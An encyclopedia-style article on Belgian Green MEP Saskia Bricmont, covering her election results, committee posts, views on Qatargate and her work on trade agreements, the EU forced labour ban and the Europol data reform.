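# Saskia Bricmont: Ecolo politician and Greens/EFA Member of the European Parliament

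## Education, work before 2019 and two elections

Saskia Bricmont is a Belgian politician from Ecolo, the green party of French-speaking Belgium. Since 2019 she has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) in the Greens/EFA group, which combines green parties with the regionalist parties of the European Free Alliance. She works mostly on civil liberties, migration, trade and surveillance.

### Before Parliament

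Bricmont says she did not plan to go into politics. About two years into her first term, she told The Brussels Times' *Belgium Uncomplicated*, an interview series with Belgian politicians, that she had chosen political science and European studies because the courses interested her. As a student she spent time in Canada and in Madrid, where she volunteered in a shop run by the charity Oxfam. Through fair trade she met people who were active for the greens, and she eventually joined Ecolo. She first worked for the party locally and then, after her studies, as an adviser on European and international affairs.

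She also sat on the town council of Ath, in the Walloon province of Hainaut. EU Agenda's *Saskia Bricmont*, a short online profile, gives the dates as 2012 to 2015. They are probably right, because the profile's tone ("Feminist, committed, enthusiast") suggests that she or her office supplied the text. Walloon councils sit for six years, so she left about halfway through, though it is unclear why.

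In 2014 she ran for the European Parliament and lost. Ecolo won a single seat that year, and it went to Philippe Lamberts. Her last job before she became an MEP was at regional level, where she worked with municipalities on renewable energy. She told The Brussels Times that this work taught her how much EU legislation matters on the ground, and that it made her decide to stand. (She must mean the 2019 race, since she had already run once.)

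The order of these steps is clear enough, but the only year before 2019 that Bricmont gives in the interview is 2014, when she stood as a candidate. It is therefore unclear when she advised Ecolo, for how long, or whether she sat on the council in Ath at the same time. She also does not name her university or her regional employer.

### The French-speaking electoral college

For European Parliament elections, Belgium divides its voters by language into three electoral colleges, each with its own party lists and seats. In 2024 the Dutch-speaking college elected thirteen MEPs, the French-speaking college eight and the German-speaking college one.

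For most Belgians, their address determines which electoral college they vote in. Brussels is the main exception, along with Rhode-Saint-Genèse, a municipality on the Flemish side of the city's border. Voters there first choose the French or Dutch college and then see its lists, according to a guide to the voting screens from Belgium's interior ministry (SPF Intérieur, 2019).

In the 2024 European election, 436,355 Brussels voters cast a valid ballot for a French-speaking list and 70,583 for a Dutch-speaking one, according to SPF Intérieur's official results, *Elections du 09 juin 2024* (2024). An MEP from the French-speaking college therefore represents Wallonia and most of Brussels. Ecolo did better in Brussels, where it took about 15% of the college's vote in 2024, than in Wallonia, where it took about 9%. In Hainaut, Bricmont's home province, it took under 7%, though it took a little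 over 10% in the canton of Ath.

The college allocates its eight seats by the D'Hondt method. Officials divide each list's vote total by one, two, three and so on, and the eight highest results each earn a seat. No list needs a minimum share of the vote, but with only eight seats a small party can easily win none.

### From two seats to one

In May 2019 Ecolo won about a fifth of the college's vote and two of its eight seats, which went to Lamberts and Bricmont. The Socialists and the liberal Mouvement Réformateur (MR) also won two seats each. The European Parliament's *Seats by political group* records the same balance at the end of the term.

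Lamberts was not on the 2024 ballot. SPF Intérieur's candidate list, *Elections européenne, fédérale et régionale du 9 juin 2024* (2024), has Bricmont first for Ecolo and Olivier De Schutter, a jurist and then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, second.

| List | Votes in 2024 | Share | Seats at the end of the 2019–2024 term | Seats won in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (liberal) | 900,413 | 34.88% | 2 | 3 |
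| PS (socialist) | 529,697 | 20.52% | 2 | 2 |
| PTB (radical left) | 397,055 | 15.38% | 1 | 1 |
| Les Engagés (centrist) | 368,668 | 14.28% | 1 | 1 |
| Ecolo | 259,745 | 10.06% | 2 | 1 |
| DéFI (liberal, strongest in Brussels) | 75,243 | 2.91% | 0 | 0 |
| Anticapitalistes | 50,758 | 1.97% | 0 | 0 |

In effect, one seat moved from Ecolo to MR. The seat Ecolo kept was the last of the eight to be allocated. The next-highest quotient was MR's fourth, 225,103, so Ecolo would have lost that seat too if about 35,000 of its voters had stayed at home. To keep its second seat, Ecolo would have needed more votes than the Socialists got, or about double its actual total.

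The contest for that one seat was closer than the list order suggests. Belgian voters can mark the top of a list, which endorses the party's ranking, or mark one or more names on it. De Schutter received 55,984 preference votes, 2,792 more than Bricmont's 53,192, but Bricmont won the seat because of how Belgian law uses ballots that name no candidate.

According to the ministry's explanatory note, officials add the ballots marked only at the top of the list (145,262 for Ecolo) to those marked only for substitutes, the reserve candidates who step in when an MEP leaves (5,757). Half of that sum, 75,510 votes, goes into a pool. Officials then give these votes to candidates in list order, raising each one's total to at most an "eligibility figure", which is the list's total vote divided by one more than its number of seats. That figure was 129,873 for Ecolo. Bricmont stood first on the list and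 received the whole pool, which raised her total from 53,192 to 128,702, still below the eligibility figure. No pool votes were left for De Schutter, who stayed on 55,984.

So Bricmont owes her second term to Ecolo's decision to put her first on its list. It seems a bit unfair to say that the party overruled its voters, because some 56% of Ecolo's ballots were marked at the top of the list and not beside any name, which meant those voters accepted the party's ranking.

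Groen, Ecolo's Dutch-speaking counterpart, also won one seat in 2024, for Sara Matthieu. Bricmont is Ecolo's only MEP in the current Parliament, so she has no party colleague there to cover the files that matter to French-speaking greens when she can't.

### What the posts mean

Most of the work on an EU law happens in the Parliament's committees, before the full chamber votes. Full members of a committee can speak and vote. Substitutes can also attend and speak, but they vote only in place of an absent full member from the same political group.

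Each file has a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the committee's text and leads the work on it. The other groups each appoint a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file and negotiates amendments with the rapporteur. Once Parliament has a position, the rapporteur negotiates the final wording with the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission in a trilogue, and the shadows normally take part. If a file touches several committees, one of them usually writes the report and the others send it opinions, which carry less weight. A group's coordinator leads its work in one committee and speaks for it when the committee shares out files, and so has a say in which issues the group contests.

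According to Bricmont, the negotiating meetings usually run in English, because they have no interpreters. In debates she speaks French.

Bricmont takes on many files in committees where she is only a substitute. MEPs sign a declaration on conflicts of interest when they take on a file, and the European Parliament's *Declarations Saskia BRICMONT* lists 25 of hers from July 2024 to March 2026 (a few files appear twice). In 22 she is shadow rapporteur, which means she negotiates for Greens/EFA, a fairly small group, on a text that somebody else drafts. In the other three she is rapporteur. Thirteen of the declarations are for the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), where she is a full member. The other twelve are for the Committee on International Trade (INTA) and the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), where she is a substitute. All three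 rapporteur posts are in INTA and IMCO, and two of them are for opinions.

Bricmont asked to join the INTA and LIBE committees. She traces her interest in trade to Oxfam, and told The Brussels Times that her priority was to make trade compatible with human rights and environmental rights. LIBE attracted her because of migration, on which she considers her view a minority one in a Parliament that is "too conservative". Her interest in data protection came later. She said that the more she worked on surveillance, the more she saw its connection with fundamental rights, freedom of expression and the rights of journalists. This may explain how she came to be a member of the Parliament's inquiry into the Pegasus spyware.

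At the time of the interview, Ecolo was in the federal, Walloon and Brussels governments. This gave Bricmont another way to influence EU laws, because Belgium needs a position on each one in the Council. She said she kept in close contact with the national politicians who worked on the same files, so that the greens would take the same position in Parliament and the Council.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
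| LIBE, full member | since 2019 |
| INTA, substitute | 2019 to February 2020 |
| INTA, full member | February 2020 to 2024 |
| INTA, substitute | since 2024 |
| IMCO, substitute | since 2024 |
| LIBE vice-coordinator for Greens/EFA | in post in April 2024 |
| LIBE coordinator for Greens/EFA | in post by January 2026 |
| Delegation for the Maghreb countries, full member | in post in April 2024 |
| Euro-Mediterranean and Canada delegations, substitute | in post in April 2024 |
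| Mercosur delegation and Australia and New Zealand delegation, full member | in post by January 2026 |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) delegation, substitute | in post by January 2026 |

The Parliament's delegations maintain contacts with other countries and their parliaments but do not write laws. Bricmont's changed from North Africa and Canada in her first term to South America and the Pacific in her second. Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, overlaps with her trade work. EU Agenda's profile also lists her as co-chair of the intergroup on children's rights, an informal group of MEPs from different political groups.

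Bricmont became coordinator during her second term, by 21 January 2026 at the latest, but the exact date is uncertain. Greens/EFA's *Saskia Bricmont* (2024), dated 9 April 2024, lists her as vice-coordinator. An undated version, Greens/EFA's *Saskia Bricmont*, lists her as an ordinary member of LIBE. It must be later than the 2024 election because it already includes her second-term seats as a substitute in IMCO and INTA. Greens/EFA's *Saskia Bricmont* (2026), dated 21 January 2026, lists her as coordinator.

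Greens/EFA's *Saskia Bricmont* (2026) still listed her in the same posts on 11 March 2026. In June 2026, *Saskia BRICMONT* (2026) on MP of the Week, an independent site that tracks MEPs' meetings, still listed her in LIBE, INTA and IMCO. Parliament re-forms its committees halfway through each five-year term, next in early 2027. She therefore probably still holds all of these posts in December 2026, but they may have changed since the summer.

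### Lobbying and the Qatargate scandal

In December 2022 a corruption scandal, which the press named Qatargate, broke in the European Parliament. Investigators suspected that foreign states, including Qatar, had paid current and former MEPs for influence. Bricmont gave her view of the scandal in an interview with the journalist Pauline Deneubourg on 28 January 2023. The Rotary club of Lessines, a town near Ath, reproduces the text without naming the newspaper that published it.

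Bricmont told Deneubourg (2023), in *Scandale au Parlement européen*, that she was less surprised by the scandal's existence than shocked by its scale. In her view, meetings with lobbyists and foreign delegations inform parliamentary work, and it is up to MEPs to notice when contact turns into interference. She wanted everyone to be able to see these meetings, but did not call for MEPs to stop holding them. She said that she lists every gift (occasionally a bottle of wine or a calendar), trip and meeting, and that when she is in charge of a file she publishes a "legislative footprint", a record of how she arrived at her position and at the text. The Greens/EFA group had imposed these declarations on itself, but she complained that not everybody in other groups made them.

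Bricmont says she declares everything, which can be partly checked, at least for her second term. The European Parliament's *Past meetings Saskia BRICMONT* lists a wide range of contacts, including a Walloon farmers' federation, an association that came to talk about textile waste, and campaigners on time limits for prosecuting child sexual abuse. Her staff held some of the meetings without her. MP of the Week counts 82 published meetings with 80 different organisations between July 2024 and June 2026, ranking her 284th out of 718 MEPs. That is above the middle, but hardly exceptional given her claim. The count does not show whether an MEP with few published meetings met few lobbyists or left meetings unreported.

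The same site found a related meeting on record for only three of the 23 files she followed as shadow rapporteur. It marks this figure as low-confidence because it matches meetings to files by procedure code alone, so it doesn't count any meeting she published without a code. She may also have had no lobby meetings on some of those files.

Her main complaint in 2023 was that a panel of MEPs judged other MEPs' conflicts of interest, an arrangement she found indefensible. She asked for independent oversight, with sanctions heavy enough to deter members from ignoring their obligations. She argued that without them a culture of impunity would continue.

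She said that a Green MEP had made recommendations along these lines in 2016 and that Parliament had shelved them. In her view, such rules might not have stopped all the corruption, since nothing can be done about greed, but they would have allowed closer supervision of someone like Pier Antonio Panzeri, the former MEP at the centre of the case.

Bricmont was not optimistic about the response. Every group had called for stricter rules in front of the cameras at the December 2022 plenary session, but a month later she saw much less enthusiasm in less public meetings. She thought the proposals from the Parliament's president went in the right direction, but they included neither independent control nor sanctions. She warned that the far right would benefit if nothing changed before the next elections.

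## Trade agreements and the ban on goods made with forced labour

Few MEPs would object to Bricmont's aim of making trade compatible with human rights and environmental protection. MEPs disagree about whether the EU should demand reforms before opening its market or work for them afterwards, and about how to respond when a trading partner breaks its promises.

### Vietnam

Her first large trade file was a pair of agreements with Vietnam, on which she was shadow rapporteur. The free trade agreement removes almost all tariffs over ten years. The investment protection agreement sets up a court system for disputes between foreign investors and governments.

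Parliament can accept or reject such agreements, but it can't amend them. It can also adopt a non-binding resolution alongside its vote, stating its opinion. Bricmont's amendments were to these resolutions, so they could not have changed the text of either agreement. Parltrack, a site that republishes Parliament's records, lists her amendments on the trade agreement in *49 Amendments of Saskia BRICMONT related to 2018/0356M(NLE)* and those on the investment agreement in *24 Amendments of Saskia BRICMONT related to 2018/0358M(NLE)*.

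Bricmont complained that the Commission had never assessed how the trade agreement would affect human rights in Vietnam. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, had called this maladministration in 2016. Bricmont also thought the chapter on labour and the environment was too weak. It is binding, but the agreement's general dispute procedure does not cover it, and Vietnam faces no trade sanctions if it breaks the rules. She proposed that Vietnam should get lower tariffs on fish only once it had met the conditions for lifting the Commission's 2017 warning about illegal fishing.

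Other amendments by Bricmont, who had been an MEP for little more than four months, dealt with free expression. She noted that the number of prisoners of conscience in Vietnam had risen from 75 in 2013, around the start of the negotiations, to 128 in 2019. She also wanted the country to bring its Cybersecurity Law into line with its human rights obligations before the EU ratified the agreement.

Bricmont spoke for Greens/EFA in the plenary debate of 11 February 2020 on the EU–Vietnam free trade agreement (European Parliament, *Az EU–Vietnám szabadkereskedelmi megállapodás megkötése*, 2020). Her main argument was that independent unions could not emerge until Vietnam changed its penal code as well as its labour code. Vietnam had reformed its labour code to allow workers to organise within their companies, but it could still imprison people for "anti-state propaganda". She also raised the case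 of Pham Chi Dung, an imprisoned independent journalist. According to Raphaël Glucksmann, a French MEP in the Socialist group, the authorities had arrested the journalist because he wrote to Parliament asking it not to approve the agreement as it stood.

Her economic argument was weaker. She cited a Commission forecast that by 2035 the EU's exports to Vietnam would grow by €8 billion and Vietnam's exports to the EU by €15 billion, increasing the EU's trade deficit. But a larger deficit with one country does not show that the EU loses from the trade. Her point that the European timber, textile and rice producers she had met wanted a delay was stronger, because they would lose from cheaper imports.

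Supporters of the agreements did not deny the repression, but they thought the EU would have more influence in Vietnam with an agreement than without one. Phil Hogan, then the trade commissioner, said that Vietnam had ratified six of the eight core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, and planned to ratify the other two by 2023. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish conservative who had visited Vietnam with a parliamentary delegation, said that everybody the delegation met, including human rights activists, had urged it to ratify the agreements.

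Bernd Lange, a German Social Democrat, listed what Parliament had already obtained in two years of talks. Vietnam had accepted an implementation plan under ILO supervision and independent members on its civil society advisory groups, and Parliament's human rights subcommittee had gained a place in the EU's human rights dialogue with Vietnam. These concessions support the case for consent, but also the case for delay, because Vietnam made them while it was waiting for Parliament's vote and might have made more if it had waited longer. Campaigners took the same view in a letter that Human Rights Watch (2020) published a week before the debate, asking MEPs to postpone consent until Vietnam met verifiable benchmarks. But Bricmont told the chamber that Vietnam had flatly refused her group's requests on the penal code, which suggests that a delay might not have achieved the reform she cared about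 most. The refusal gave her a good reason to vote no, but a weaker one to ask for a postponement.

Parliament refused to postpone the vote and, on 12 February, approved the trade agreement by 401 votes to 192, with 40 abstentions, and the investment agreement by 407 to 188, with 53 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament ratifies EU/Vietnam trade agreements*. The Greens/EFA group voted against both (Greens/EFA, 2020), although Heidi Hautala, its coordinator in INTA, said only that the group could not "yet" support the deal. Vietnam ratified the ILO's convention on abolishing forced labour later that year, but missed its own 2023 target for ratifying the one on freedom of association. The missed target supports Bricmont's doubts about promises that Vietnam would only have to keep after the vote.

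### The forced labour ban

The EU's ban on goods made with forced labour applies to individual products, whether they come from the EU or elsewhere, and does not depend on a foreign government's promises. The ILO estimates that about 27.6 million people are in forced labour.

Greens/EFA had campaigned for a ban before the Commission proposed one in September 2022. With two human rights organisations, the group published its own draft, Anti-Slavery International's *A model law with the key elements for an EU Regulation* (2022), based on American trade law. INTA and IMCO handled the Commission's proposal jointly. Bricmont was the group's shadow rapporteur in INTA, and Anna Cavazzini, a German Green who chaired IMCO, was its shadow rapporteur there. Bricmont signed 123 amendments, but Greens MEPs tabled most of theirs together, so it is hard to tell which ideas were hers.

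Under the final law, anyone can report suspected forced labour. The Commission investigates cases outside the EU, and national authorities investigate cases inside it. They first ask the company what it has done about the risk, and open a full investigation if they still have good reason to suspect a violation. The investigation can include inspections, both inside and outside Europe. If they find forced labour at any stage of production, they ban the product from sale, import and export. They also order the company to withdraw what is already on the market and to donate, recycle or destroy it. Customs officers then stop further deliveries at the border.

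A company that ignores the order can be fined, and one that removes forced labour from its supply chain can get the ban lifted, according to the European Parliament's *Products made with forced labour to be banned from EU single market*. The law exempts some goods whose disposal would disrupt a strategic or critical supply chain. Clare Daly, an Irish MEP in the Left group, called this "an absolute joke".

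The Greens wanted a stricter procedure. Their amendments, listed in Parltrack's *130 Amendments of Anna CAVAZZINI related to 2022/0269(COD)*, would have removed the preliminary questions to the company and given investigators 30 days to decide whether there was reasonable evidence of a violation. The company would then have had to prove that it had not used forced labour. Supporters of shifting the burden of proof argued that companies know their supply chains better than the authorities do and can quickly show that a product was made without forced labour, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rapporteurs outline their future report on regulation against forced labour* from April 2023.

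Under the amendments, a company would also have to provide remediation to the workers, such as compensation or the return of confiscated passports, before it could sell the product again. The amendments waived this condition where a state imposes the forced labour, presumably because a company can do little for people whom a government is coercing.

| Point | What the Greens asked for | Final law |
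|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | On the company | On the authorities |
| Investigations | By the Commission as well as national authorities | By the Commission for cases outside the EU, by national authorities inside it |
| Regions with state-imposed forced labour | The Commission can presume that goods involve forced labour | Investigators take the region into account, with the help of a Commission database |
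| Lifting a ban | The company ends the forced labour and makes amends to victims | The company ends the forced labour |

The committees adopted much of this on 16 October 2023, by 66 votes to none with 10 abstentions. Their text made remediation a condition for returning a product to the market, according to the European Parliament's *Towards an EU ban on products made with forced labour*. Around that time, according to Greens/EFA, Bricmont called for the same penalties across the EU and a larger role for the Commission, which she said would make the law easier for governments and companies to apply. She got the larger role for the Commission in negotiations with the Council, but not compulsory remediation, which the Council would not accept.

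Critics mostly accepted the ban's aim but worried about its cost. Andrey Kovatchev, a Bulgarian conservative, complained in his amendments (Parltrack, *77 Amendments of Andrey KOVATCHEV related to 2022/0269(COD)*) that the Commission had skipped its usual impact assessment, so nobody had estimated the costs or checked whether the ban complied with world trade rules. In the final debate, transcribed in the European Parliament's *Forbud mod produkter fremstillet ved tvangsarbejde på EU-markedet* (2024), the Dutch conservative Michiel Hoogeveen said that small businesses would not know how to comply and doubted that remediation was feasible. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, argued that protecting human rights is primarily the state's job, so she welcomed the decision to have public authorities gather the proof.

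Hahn's argument is reasonable for a small importer with little power over its suppliers. It works less well for a region such as Xinjiang in China, where the state imposes the labour and can keep inspectors out. The final law partly deals with this by letting investigators decide on the evidence they have if a company or government refuses to cooperate, though a presumption would still have been simpler.

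Parliament adopted the law on 23 April 2024 by 555 votes to 6, with 45 abstentions. In Greens/EFA's *EU expected to ban products made with forced labour* (2024), Bricmont called the law a "huge victory" because it fully covered forced labour imposed by states. She regretted that remediation was not a condition for lifting a ban.

The law applies from 14 December 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it will work. Much will depend on whether there are enough staff. During the debate, the Commission warned that it had no money for the extra officials it would need to take on most of the cases, as the law was going to require.

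### Mercosur

The agreement with Mercosur, whose members include Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, has been far more controversial. The two sides reached a first deal in 2019 and concluded the negotiations in December 2024. Bricmont has been shadow rapporteur on the agreement since 19 March 2025, according to MP of the Week.

She opposes the agreement outright. When the Commission sent it to the Council in 2025, she said in Greens/EFA's *Bad for Europe, dangerous for the planet* that it was harmful to people, the planet and Europe's strategic autonomy. She has since focused more on farmers, who fear competition from South American producers. According to Greens/EFA, she said in January 2026 that the governments' vote for the agreement showed contempt for farmers and that taxpayers would pay for the damage to jobs and health.

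Her published meetings on the subject show the same leaning. She lists five, none of them with exporters: three with the Walloon farmers' federation, one with the European farm lobby Copa-Cogeca and one with the rainforest campaign group Planète Amazon.

The Commission's case for the agreement is mainly economic. Mercosur countries charge tariffs of up to 35% on cars, and the Commission expects EU exporters to save about €4 billion a year in duties. Supporters also see new markets as protection against American tariffs. Bricmont shares their dislike of Washington's trade policy and told Euronews that the EU had given in to it (*'EU-US trade deal is a total capitulation to Trump,' MEP Bricmont says*, 2026). But she does not accept the Mercosur agreement as the remedy.

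In response to farmers' concerns, supporters of the EU-Mercosur agreement point to a safeguard that lets the EU suspend lower tariffs on farm imports if those imports harm EU producers. Bricmont was shadow rapporteur on this law too. Parliament adopted its position on 10 February 2026 by 483 votes to 102, with 67 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Clause de sauvegarde bilatérale prévue par l’accord de partenariat UE-Mercosur* (2026). The safeguard addresses part of the farmers' complaint but does not address deforestation.

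Bricmont also objects to how the Commission handled ratification. An agreement that covers both trade and politics normally needs the approval of every national parliament. In Belgium, the regional parliaments must approve it too, and in 2016 Wallonia used this power to hold up the EU's agreement with Canada. The Commission put the trade part of the Mercosur agreement in a separate text, which needs approval only from the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments.

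She called the governments' vote a "denial of democracy". That seems too strong for the split alone, since elected governments approved the agreement and MEPs had yet to vote on it. Her complaint became more convincing in late February 2026, when the Commission decided to apply the trade part provisionally before Parliament had voted. The Brussels Times' *Belgian francophone MEPs accuse Commission of 'forcing through' Mercosur deal* reported the accusation by French-speaking Belgian MEPs.

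By then the agreement was also before the EU's Court of Justice. The EU and Mercosur had signed it on 17 January (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Four days later Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Court whether it is compatible with the EU treaties (European Parliament, 2026). The idea had support well beyond the greens. In November 2025 the French Senate's European affairs committee had backed a similar request (Sénat, *Saisir la Cour de justice de l’UE*, 2025).

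Belgium asked the Court for an opinion on the Canada agreement in September 2017 and received it in April 2019. At that pace, the Court would give its opinion on the Mercosur agreement in about September 2027. The trade part of that agreement therefore probably applies provisionally in December 2026, without Parliament's consent, and Bricmont's group will have another chance to vote it down.

### Customs and online marketplaces

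The forced labour ban depends on customs officers, who cannot tell by looking at a product whether forced labour was used to make it. They need information about the product and its maker, which is harder to get when goods arrive as small parcels from online sellers. Bricmont drafted a committee opinion on the reform of EU customs rules (2023/0156), which the Commission proposed in 2023 partly to make online platforms responsible for the goods they bring in. In 2025 she was also shadow rapporteur on an IMCO report about the safety of products from online shops outside the EU (2025/2037). That report makes recommendations but does not change the law. On these two files, unlike on Mercosur, she heard from companies with a direct commercial interest in the rules. MP of the Week lists meetings with the Chinese marketplace Alibaba, the port of Antwerp-Bruges, the retail association EuroCommerce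 and Back Market, which sells refurbished electronics.

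## Europol's powers over personal data

Europol, the EU's police agency, helps national police forces fight terrorism, cybercrime, drug trafficking and other serious crime, mostly by analysing data that they send to its headquarters in The Hague. It cannot arrest people or search their homes. Between 2020 and 2022 Bricmont was shadow rapporteur on a reform of Europol's powers, and she tried to limit whose data it could analyse.

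### The dispute with the data protection supervisor

Europol wants large data sets because it can use them to connect cases in different countries. When Belgian police seize a server, they may find messages from thousands of people without knowing which of them also appear in a Spanish investigation. Europol can compare the data from both cases. In early 2021 Belgian, Dutch and French police broke into Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service popular with drug traffickers, and Europol helped them analyse the messages.

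Under a 2016 regulation, Europol could process data only on the groups of people listed in Annex II: suspects, convicted criminals, people likely to commit a serious crime, their contacts, victims, witnesses and informants. A seized server also holds data on people outside these groups, and Europol usually can't tell who they are until it has analysed the data. It therefore kept large data sets for long periods without sorting them.

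The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, reprimanded Europol for this in September 2020. It warned that people could be wrongly linked to a crime.

### The Commission's proposal and Bricmont's amendments

On 9 December 2020, the Commission proposed rules that would let Europol analyse large data sets for a specific investigation, receive data directly from companies and use personal data to develop algorithms. The Commission estimated that Europol would need about €180 million and 160 more posts over the EU's seven-year budget period, according to Parltrack.

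Bricmont responded the same day in Greens/EFA's *Europol reform and counter-terrorism agenda must protect people, preserve rights* (2020). She accepted that Europol "may need some reforms", but said the proposals were "just meant to legalise illegal practices". She also complained that the reform came two years early, before anyone had properly evaluated the existing rules. That was a fair complaint about procedure, but waiting two years would still have left Europol without a clear legal way to sort the data it received.

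Parltrack's *Activities of Saskia BRICMONT related to 2020/0349(COD)* lists 180 amendments by her on the Europol file, compared with 123 on the forced labour ban. MEPs tabled 464 on the Europol file in all. She often tabled two to the same passage, apparently one to delete it and one to soften it if the deletion failed. Some only changed the tone, for example by replacing the Commission's "criminals" with "people engaged in criminal activities".

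The Commission wanted Europol to be able to process data on people outside the Annex II list when a specific investigation required it. Bricmont's most important amendment would have allowed Europol to process data from an investigation file only if the data concerned people on the list. This would have removed the new power and much of the reason for the reform.

She also wanted to stop Europol staff from giving court evidence that came from intercepted private communications. National police could still have used such messages, but the proposal was bold in the year of the Sky ECC police operation. A related amendment, which was easier to defend, would have given defence lawyers access to the material they needed to check how Europol had obtained its evidence.

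| Issue | Commission proposal | Bricmont's amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside the Annex II list | Europol can process their data for a specific investigation | Europol cannot process their data | Europol can process their data for a specific investigation |
| Data for developing algorithms | Personal data | Anonymised data only | Personal data, with safeguards |
| Research that could lead to high-risk AI | Europol's director approves it | The EDPS and a parliamentary scrutiny group must also approve it | Europol's director approves it |
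| Fundamental rights officer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forum of fundamental rights experts | No | Yes, to advise Europol | Yes, to advise the scrutiny group |

MEPs and members of national parliaments monitor Europol through the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group. Bricmont wanted to give the group two full seats on the agency's management board and a veto over high-risk AI projects. That would have made it partly responsible for decisions it is supposed to scrutinise.

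### One amendment and the adopted text

Part of one of Bricmont's amendments, number 219, appears almost word for word in the law. It concerns the technology that Europol develops for national police. Bricmont wanted "transparency, explainability, fairness, accountability and responsibility" to guide this work, and wanted to require that new tools not undermine fundamental rights or discriminate. According to Parltrack's summary, the adopted text keeps the first four principles and the protection of fundamental rights, but drops "responsibility" and replaces the reference to discrimination with a general duty to comply with EU law.

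These principles are common in EU documents on AI, so she may not have been the only source of the wording. The law left out the more important part of her amendment, which would have limited Europol's research to anonymised data. Europol can use personal data where a project strictly requires it.

There is a practical case for the law's approach, because Europol could hardly test a tool that matches names or faces on data that contains neither. But the data may concern people under no suspicion, who will probably never learn that Europol used it. To limit the harm, the law requires Europol to keep the data in a separate environment and to tell the EDPS about a project before it begins. Europol may not pass the data on or use it to make decisions about individuals.

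Another of her amendments, number 239, was for a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law. She wanted Europol's new tasks balanced with stronger safeguards, "increased accountability and liability" and more oversight, including by parliaments. A very similar sentence appears in Parliament's negotiating position, in a document published by the German transparency site FragDenStaat, and in the text agreed with the Council of the EU. This was a limited success, because a recital can help a court interpret a law but does not create obligations by itself.

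### From Parliament's position to the final vote

The rapporteur was Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish conservative from the European People's Party (EPP). His draft report of May 2021 broadly welcomed the Commission's proposal, according to Riehle's *European Parliament Discussion on New Europol Regulation*. LIBE adopted its position on 12 October 2021, according to European Sources Online. The position included the fundamental rights officer and annual reports to the scrutiny group, but kept the main new powers.

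On 20 October, a group of civil society organisations urged MEPs to reject the position. Their letter, Statewatch's *Vote on LIBE draft report on the revision of Europol’s mandate* (2021), argued that the draft did little to balance Europol's new powers with democratic oversight. The plenary approved the position on 21 October, and trilogues with the Council then began.

On 3 January 2022, while negotiations continued, the EDPS ordered Europol to delete data on people with no established link to a crime. It gave Europol six months to sort each new data set and a year to deal with the data it already held.

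The negotiators reached a deal on 1 February, four weeks after the order. The deal included a transitional rule for the disputed data. National authorities, the European Public Prosecutor's Office and Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, could ask Europol to apply its new powers to data it already had. Europol could then keep using this data to support their investigations.

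Bricmont said in Agence Europe's *Europol’s new mandate welcomed by EPP and Renew Europe* that the discovery of illegal practices had led to a law that would retroactively legalise them. In her view, letting Europol override the European Data Protection Supervisor's order undermined the supervisor's authority. Her colleague Patrick Breyer, a German MEP from the Pirate Party, wrote in *Agreement reached on new Europol mandate* that Greens/EFA had strongly opposed the reform in the trilogues. He warned that Europol would be able to analyse the phone movements and air travel of people who were not under suspicion.

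Bricmont was largely right about the effect of the transitional rule, and her comment from December 2020 proved a good prediction. It is less clear that the rule was improper, because the EDPS applies the law as it stands, and Parliament and the Council are entitled to change it. The more serious problem is that they changed it retroactively, for data that Europol should already have deleted. If Europol expects this to happen again, it has less reason to obey the EDPS.

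Parliament approved the deal on 4 May 2022 by 480 votes to 143, with 20 abstentions, as Paulic reported in *European Parliament confirms Europol’s new tasks in processing large volumes of data*. The law took effect on 28 June, according to eucrim's *Amended Europol Regulation in force*.

### What the law allows

The law lets Europol hold a large new data set for up to 18 months while it checks whether the people in it belong to the listed groups, and extend this to three years if it has good reason. Europol must inform the EDPS of an extension but does not need its permission. The Commission had proposed a limit of one year, with longer periods only if the EDPS agreed. The final law is therefore looser on this point than the proposal Bricmont had attacked.

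Europol can also analyse data on people outside the listed groups when a national authority asks for help with a specific investigation. It must first conclude that it cannot support the investigation without this data. It may then process the data for as long as it supports that investigation, but must keep the data separate from its other files.

Before the reform, companies generally had to send personal data to Europol through a national authority, but they can now send it directly. Europol analyses the data to work out which countries are concerned, and passes it to their police. This helps when an online platform finds evidence of a crime but doesn't know where the suspect or the victim lives. Europol can also exchange data with companies to stop the spread of child abuse images, or of terrorist videos after an attack. Bricmont accepted that companies needed a single contact point,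 but wanted Europol to use their data only to establish which country had jurisdiction.

The reform also made it easier to send data outside the EU. If a country has no data protection agreement with the EU, Europol can assess for itself whether the safeguards there are adequate. Bricmont's amendments would have required a formal agreement, or a Commission decision that the country protects data adequately.

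### The case for the reform

Supporters of the reform argued that organised crime crosses borders and that national police cannot find all the connections alone. Fabienne Keller, a French MEP from the liberal Renew group, called the deal a first step towards a "European FBI". Europol still had no power to arrest anyone, so the comparison is exaggerated, but it shows how far some supporters hoped to go.

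They also thought the safeguards were strong enough. Zarzalejos praised the "enhanced system of safeguards" after the final vote, according to EU Reporter (2022). In *Europol reform*, the European Parliament presented the fundamental rights officer as its own achievement and noted that the EDPS would gain new oversight powers. People can also ask what data Europol holds on them, either directly or through an authority in their own country.

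Bricmont considered the officer and the expert forum important improvements that her group had helped to achieve, but she thought they did not provide enough checks and balances. LIBE's position supports her doubts. The committee wanted the officer to advise Europol "without impeding or delaying" its activities, so the officer can warn Europol about a problem but cannot stop it from going ahead. The right to ask for one's data is also of limited use to people who have no reason to think that Europol has any.

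### The court case

When the law was published on 27 June 2022, the EDPS still criticised its effect on data protection, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor remains highly critical of Europol’s new rules*. On 16 September, the EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the two transitional articles, 74a and 74b.

The court dismissed the case as inadmissible on 6 September 2023. It accepted the Council's objection that the EDPS could not bring such an action. One of its reasons was that the EDPS could not rely on its own deletion order, because an administrative decision cannot affect a law. The court therefore did not decide whether applying the new rules to old data was lawful.

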